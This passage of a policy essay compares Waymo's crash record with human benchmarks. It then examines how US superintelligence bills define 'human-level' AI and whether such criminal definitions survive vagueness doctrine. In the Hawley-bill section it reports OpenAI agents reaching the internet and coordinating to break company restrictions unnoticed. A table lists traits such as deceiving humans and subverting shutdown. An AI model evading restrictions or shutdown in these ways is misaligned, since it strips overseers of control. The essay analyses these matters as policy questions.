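The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas. They exclude freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, since the mileage data are annual averages.

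A second adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal road safety agency, while human drivers often don't report crashes to the police. The agency estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't make this correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes its advantage look smaller than it is.

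The figure for serious injuries is imprecise because it rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. But chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes were 96 percent below the benchmark for collisions between vehicles at intersections and 93 percent below for those involving pedestrians. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48 percent below, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In many of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, found that Waymo vehicles rear-ended others 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often.

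That study is an important check because Waymo didn't conduct it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how the institute's researchers read crash narratives and judged which incidents a person would have had to report to the police. They counted only 22 percent of 736 crashes across the industry as reportable. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. The result doesn't depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 crashes, so even if the researchers had missed half of its reportable crashes, its rate would still have been more than a third lower.

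Results for single cities are less stable. Collision Repair Mag reports that IIHS found a crash rate 35 percent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have about two reportable crashes. Waymo reports a 90 percent lower rate of injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two analyses cover different years and IIHS also counts crashes in which nobody was hurt.

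A harder problem is that many Waymo cars have nobody inside to be injured. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crash reports from all American operators with police-reported human crashes. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes. The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on who was in the car.

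Jang also warns against using towing to measure severity. In the federal data, operators had only their own vehicle towed after 791 crashes, while the other party's was towed after 159. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Counting every tow made driverless cars look unusually prone to serious reversing crashes, but none of those crashes qualified as serious when Jang ignored tows of the driverless car. Ignoring empty cars has the opposite effect and makes automated driving look better than it is.

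All of these comparisons use ordinary human driving, but British law sets a higher standard. The draft British principles say that human data should represent drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Waymo explains that it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims did compare Waymo with people driving newer cars, which have better safety features, and Waymo's advantage hardly changed.

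To match Waymo, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82 percent below the average. If one mile in ten is driven carelessly, careless miles would have to be about 47 times as dangerous as careful ones for that to be true. That seems unlikely, so Waymo probably meets the British standard in the areas where it operates. But this inference relies on an invented share of careless driving, so a regulator could not use it as a measurement.

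### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Before Waymo puts its software on the road, it compares the software in simulation with a model of an attentive human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes this model, called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Its reaction times come from people who were watching the road when a conflict began. The model responds more slowly when a surprising event takes longer to unfold. Its braking resembles that of the first UN model, but it can also swerve.

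The test covers situations that another road user causes, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo groups these by the kind of conflict and who else is involved. Its software must do at least as well as NIEON in every group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. Good performance around cars therefore can't make up for poor performance around cyclists, as it could if Waymo averaged all the results.

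Kusano and colleagues can make the standard stricter by shortening the model's reaction time, which they compare to selecting a different percentile of human drivers. Their model reacts faster to pedestrians and cyclists than to vehicles. This comes closer to a percentile threshold than any of the other standards, but it covers only the reaction times of people who are already paying attention, not how often real drivers look away.

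Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human drives as well as the NIEON model all the time, since everyone sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something. The simulation also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcomes. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 percent of the serious-injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake.

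These features make the model hard to outperform, but the test leaves out conflicts that Waymo's own car starts, as well as failures of its sensors, which the company examines separately. The test also doesn't weight situations by how often they occur, so its result is not a crash rate. Waymo also chooses the model's reaction time, so a regulator that relied on NIEON would need to specify that value, as the UN did for its own model driver.

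### A minimum for permission

The draft British statement calls careful and competent driving the "minimum standard". A vehicle that falls short of it isn't permitted to drive itself. Under most thresholds for dangerous AI, by contrast, reaching the human level brings a duty or a restriction.

This difference changes what developers want to show. Waymo has a strong incentive to publish its mileage and crashes, because a good result helps it expand and missing evidence keeps its cars off the road. An AI developer facing a restriction would prefer a low score or no score at all, because missing evidence can leave its model unrestricted.

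Basing the standard on a more skilful imagined driver makes the roads safer, because a car must then reach a higher level. But if a law restricted AI models once they matched a careful and competent virologist, imagining a more skilful virologist would delay the restriction. A legislator who borrowed the driving standard because it sounded cautious could end up with a rule that took effect too late.

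Nearly everyone also accepts crashes as a measure of harm from driving, though police, insurers and developers disagree about how to count them. The Act requires the government to report every year on automated vehicles' performance, so it can check whether cars that passed the test are in fact safer. No one can check a biological threshold in the same way, because waiting to see whether models above it cause more pandemics would defeat its purpose.

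Even within driving, a fixed test becomes harder to write as the task gets broader. Regulation No. 157 could describe its main dangers in three situations because it covers lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Regulation No. 185 covers driving in general. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, it relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after release. The regulation keeps the competent and careful driver as a general concept.

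## Human-level definitions in United States superintelligence bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would base prison sentences on a comparison with a human whose abilities are unspecified, whereas the UN regulation gives its model driver a reaction time and a braking force. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

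The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause work on the most advanced systems, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence whose rules would end the pause. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the plan, propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The permanent ban depends instead on how a system compares with people.

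### "Match", "exceed" and "smarter than any human"

The summary gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one of them. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second covers systems able to devise and carry out a plan to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

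The introduced bill seems to set a higher threshold. Stan, paraphrasing its text, describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Fortune describes one that exceeds human cognitive ability. "Most" is stricter than "a broad range", which 30 domains out of 100 might satisfy. The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" is less certain, because a reporter could easily have shortened the phrase.

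Sanders set an even higher threshold in a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, where he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond our control. Such a system would exceed the whole range of human ability, well above the 50th percentile needed to match the median adult.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that surpasses even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. The word "match" in the summary's definition would therefore extend the ban to AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the definition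 already covered a released model.

### Which humans, which domains and whose test

"Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of the median adult, of a specialist in each domain, or of the best person alive. It could also mean what people can achieve collectively. The ARC Prize Foundation uses this collective standard when it describes its puzzles as 100 percent solvable by humans.

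The phrase "domains or tasks" has a similar problem, because the "or", read literally, means that a broad range of tasks within one domain is enough. Accounting software that matches people at hundreds of bookkeeping tasks would then count as superintelligent. The sponsors can't have wanted that, since Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. The word "most" avoids this result only if someone first lists all the domains or tasks. It also leaves open whether a system must reach the human level in each domain separately or can offset weak domains with strong ones.

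The clause about easy modification prevents a developer from escaping the ban by releasing a model with one ability switched off. But it also makes a model's status depend on what other people could build around it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one ARC-AGI-3 game almost perfectly with software from researchers at Duke University and scored zero without it. Whether adding that software was an easy modification depends on whether "easy" means easy for a university laboratory or for an ordinary customer.

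The summary doesn't specify a test or who would run it. In a prosecution, the government would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the system met the definition, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. Borderline cases would be very hard to win. For example, a prosecutor couldn't use SecureBio's panel of virologists to prove that o3 had passed the 90th percentile, because the panel was too small.

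### Current models under three readings

Published results from 2026 give a rough idea of how much it matters which humans AI is compared with. The results in the table below come from different systems, so the table assumes that a single leading model would do about as well as each of them.

| Domain and result | Median adult | Domain expert | Best human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific knowledge: above every human tier on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's index | Reached | Reached | Probably reached |
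| Virology troubleshooting: GPT-5.5 outscored SecureBio's whole panel | Reached | Reached | Not shown |
| Medical diagnosis: MAI-DxO 83 percent, generalists with references 36 percent | Reached | Reached for generalists, unknown for specialists | Not shown |
| Long independent tasks: about level with a skilled generalist | Reached | Not shown | Not shown |
| Abstract puzzles: above the average human in six analyses out of ten | Unclear | Not shown | Not shown |
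| Simple everyday questions: GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4 percent | Probably not reached | Probably not reached | Probably not reached |

(Nobody gave the medical cases to ordinary adults, but they would hardly have done better than the doctors. The last row assumes that a careful adult gets nearly every simple question right.)

If the standard is the median adult, the model passes in four of the six domains, which is "most," so the ban applies. If the standard is domain experts, it passes in two, or three if generalists count as experts in diagnosis, so the ban doesn't apply. If the standard is the best human, it passes in at most one.

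The expert verdict also depends on how the regulator divides up the domains. Suppose generalists count, and the regulator splits scientific knowledge into physics, chemistry and biology. If the model passes in all three, it passes in five domains out of eight instead of three out of six. It would then meet the definition of superintelligence without answering any more questions. Under the summary's wording, three out of six might already be "a broad range".

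The choice between "match" and "exceed" matters most on tasks where a model and people perform equally well. If the standard were a skilled generalist, long tasks would count towards the ban under "match" but not under "exceed".

### Earlier definitions: S. 2938 and a public statement

A year before the Sanders bill, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used nearly the same phrase in S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and can potentially modify itself to get around human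 control.

Requiring all three conditions narrows the definition considerably. A model that does well on exams but needs a person to direct every step would not qualify, however high its percentile. The third condition is harder to apply. In July 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. These agents evaded human control, but the incident doesn't show that they modified themselves. But the word "potentially" might cover any system that can write and run code. A drawback of requiring all three conditions is that a system already able to evade control would fall outside the definition until it matched people in most domains.

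Vague wording is much less harmful in Hawley's bill because meeting the definition does not carry a prison sentence. The Energy Department uses the definition to know what to look for. Developers have duties under the bill once a training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and deploying such a system without taking part in the programme carries a fine of at least $1 million a day. Meta puts the training of Llama-3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below Hawley's threshold but above the one for Sanders's pause.

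Advocates of a ban have also used a much higher standard. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* refers to systems that would surpass human abilities in nearly all domains. No result in the table puts a current model near either description, so a person could consistently sign the statement and oppose a law that bans systems for matching the median adult.

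An earlier Sanders bill, from March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors could check whether anyone is building a data centre without comparing AI with people.

### Precursor traits and the power to disempower humanity

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also prohibits systems well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen writes in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026) that it names six "precursor" traits, features of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Press reports identify five of them. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sanders's office named in the announcement as a dangerous ability to ban.

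| Precursor trait | What a court or regulator would have to decide |
| --- | --- |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | How much of the research, and how large an acceleration |
| Hacking into computers | Whether exploiting an old, well-known flaw is enough |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | How much help, for whom, and compared with what other tools |
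| Deceiving humans | Whether a poker program that bluffs is covered |
| Modifying its own functions | Whether saving notes that change later behaviour is enough |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probable) | Whether one failure in a staged test is enough |

Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. In their September press release, the sponsors said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen accepts that "greatly accelerate" is open to debate, but points out that no adverb qualifies "automate". METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to research.

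The objection is sound if the text is read literally. The sponsors could reply that they do want to stop frontier development, at least for now. They could also point out that, according to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a company could repair a model instead of destroying it. But there may currently be no way to remove a language model's ability to deceive people, and the prohibition on superintelligence, unlike the pause, is permanent.

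These traits are criteria, so they need no reference population. A definition must still set how much of each trait is enough, and the reported wording doesn't. Anthropic's threshold for automated research specifies a level, a doubling in the pace of progress, but it still proved hard to apply. Casar now wants a narrower bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

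The second definition, the ability to disempower humanity, is arguably the better test because it describes the harm the sponsors fear and covers a system with a few dangerous strengths and many ordinary weaknesses. A model that could disable power grids and outwit the people trying to stop it would qualify even if it were poor at humor and geometry. However, no one can test for this ability directly. Evaluators can only measure parts of it, such as hacking or long-term planning, and infer the whole from them. Whether a model qualifies also depends on its circumstances, since a model with access to bank accounts and a thousand copies of itself can carry out plans that an isolated one can't. The summary's reference to "undermining" the US government lowers the threshold considerably, because a successful disinformation campaign might count. As Stan and Fortune describe the introduced text,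 the second definition covers destroying or disempowering humanity and doesn't mention the government.

Some critics accept much of the plan. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but not a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". The wording matters more in a permanent ban because a ban set at the wrong level lasts until Congress amends it, rather than expiring as a pause would.

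### How courts treat vague criminal laws

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires a federal criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and to give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court can strike down a law that meets neither requirement.

In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact the prosecution has to prove, not when a clear fact is hard to prove. Whether a model outscored 90 percent of licensed pharmacists on a named exam may be hard to establish, but it is clear what has to be proved. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" is less clear because it doesn't specify which humans to compare the model with, and for current models the answer depends on the group chosen.

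*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the closest precedent. Congress had lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that was risky enough. The Court struck the clause down, but noted that many laws validly require juries to judge the riskiness of what a defendant actually did. A superintelligence trial would resemble both situations, because experts can test the actual AI system, but the human it is compared with is imaginary.

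A developer's chances of winning a vagueness challenge would depend on its system. Courts are reluctant to hear such a challenge from someone whose conduct the law plainly covers, and a system that beat every specialist at every task would be covered on any reading. The developer of a model that meets the definition only under the median-adult reading would have a much stronger case.

The state of mind that prosecutors must prove also affects concerns about vagueness. Federal law bans chemicals "substantially similar" to illegal drugs, an imprecise phrase, but in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Court held that prosecutors must prove a form of knowledge and said that this eased any concern about vagueness. Schlangen notes that the superintelligence bill also punishes reckless violations. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. The more readings a definition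 has, the easier it is for prosecutors to show that a developer knew the model might fall under one of them, so vagueness would weaken the protection that the state-of-mind requirement is supposed to give defendants.

The summary also describes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate" the ban. Attempt normally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, so prosecutors could rely on a company's plans without having to show that its model had reached human level. They would still need to show that the system the company intended to build was one the law forbids.

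"Can easily be modified" is probably the safest part of the definition, since firearms law has long used a similar phrase. Federal law counts as a gun any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Garland v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that applies this definition to some kits of parts, including one that a beginner had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. The rule lists factors such as the time, equipment and expertise required. A regulator could write a similar list for AI, perhaps treating a weekend of fine-tuning as easy but not a new training run.

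### What a regulator could settle

Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* concedes that the definition is contested, but draws on two arguments from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Broad wording also makes the ban harder to evade. If the law named 20 tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on enough of them, or avoid testing it.

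An agency could write rules with precise tests for applying a statute's broad wording. Congress may leave details to an agency and make it a crime to break the resulting rule, if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Touby v. United States* (1991), which upheld the Attorney General's power to temporarily add new drugs to the banned list. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance for criminal rules than for other rules.

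The sponsors' new department would have a board of scientific advisers. Roll Call reports that the department would write rules for AI development and approve systems before their public release. It could choose the reference population, domains and testing conditions. A rule might define a superintelligent system as one that outscores 99 percent of working specialists in at least 15 of 20 listed domains, with a margin for measurement error. With such a rule, developers would at least know what the government had to prove.

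The statute would need to grant this power expressly. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, but they respect a clear instruction from Congress for an agency to define a term. If the Act used only the phrase "human cognitive performance", a judge could conclude that it meant ordinary adults and set aside a rule based on specialists.

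Delegation wouldn't supply the missing data, because the department would still have to recruit and test the specialists in all 20 domains. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. If the permanent ban also took effect at once, people could face prison under the undefined phrase before the department had written a test. Because the bill covers possession, a later change to the test could immediately make a lawful model illegal, so the department would need to give owners time to comply.

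It could avoid most of these difficulties by following the drug laws more closely. Those laws list banned substances by name, so a dealer doesn't have to work out whether a chemical is dangerous enough. The department could likewise test a system, declare it superintelligent and notify the owner. Criminal liability would apply only to keeping or using the system after that notice. But the declaration would come after someone had built the system, which is the delay Yampolskiy warns about.

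Licensing could apply earlier. The bill would already require companies to submit plans before development begins, and Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A prosecutor can prove that a company built a system without a charter, and need not compare the system with any person to do so. The department would still have to judge whether a planned system was likely to pass the human level, but a company could challenge a refusal in civil court, where no one would face prison.
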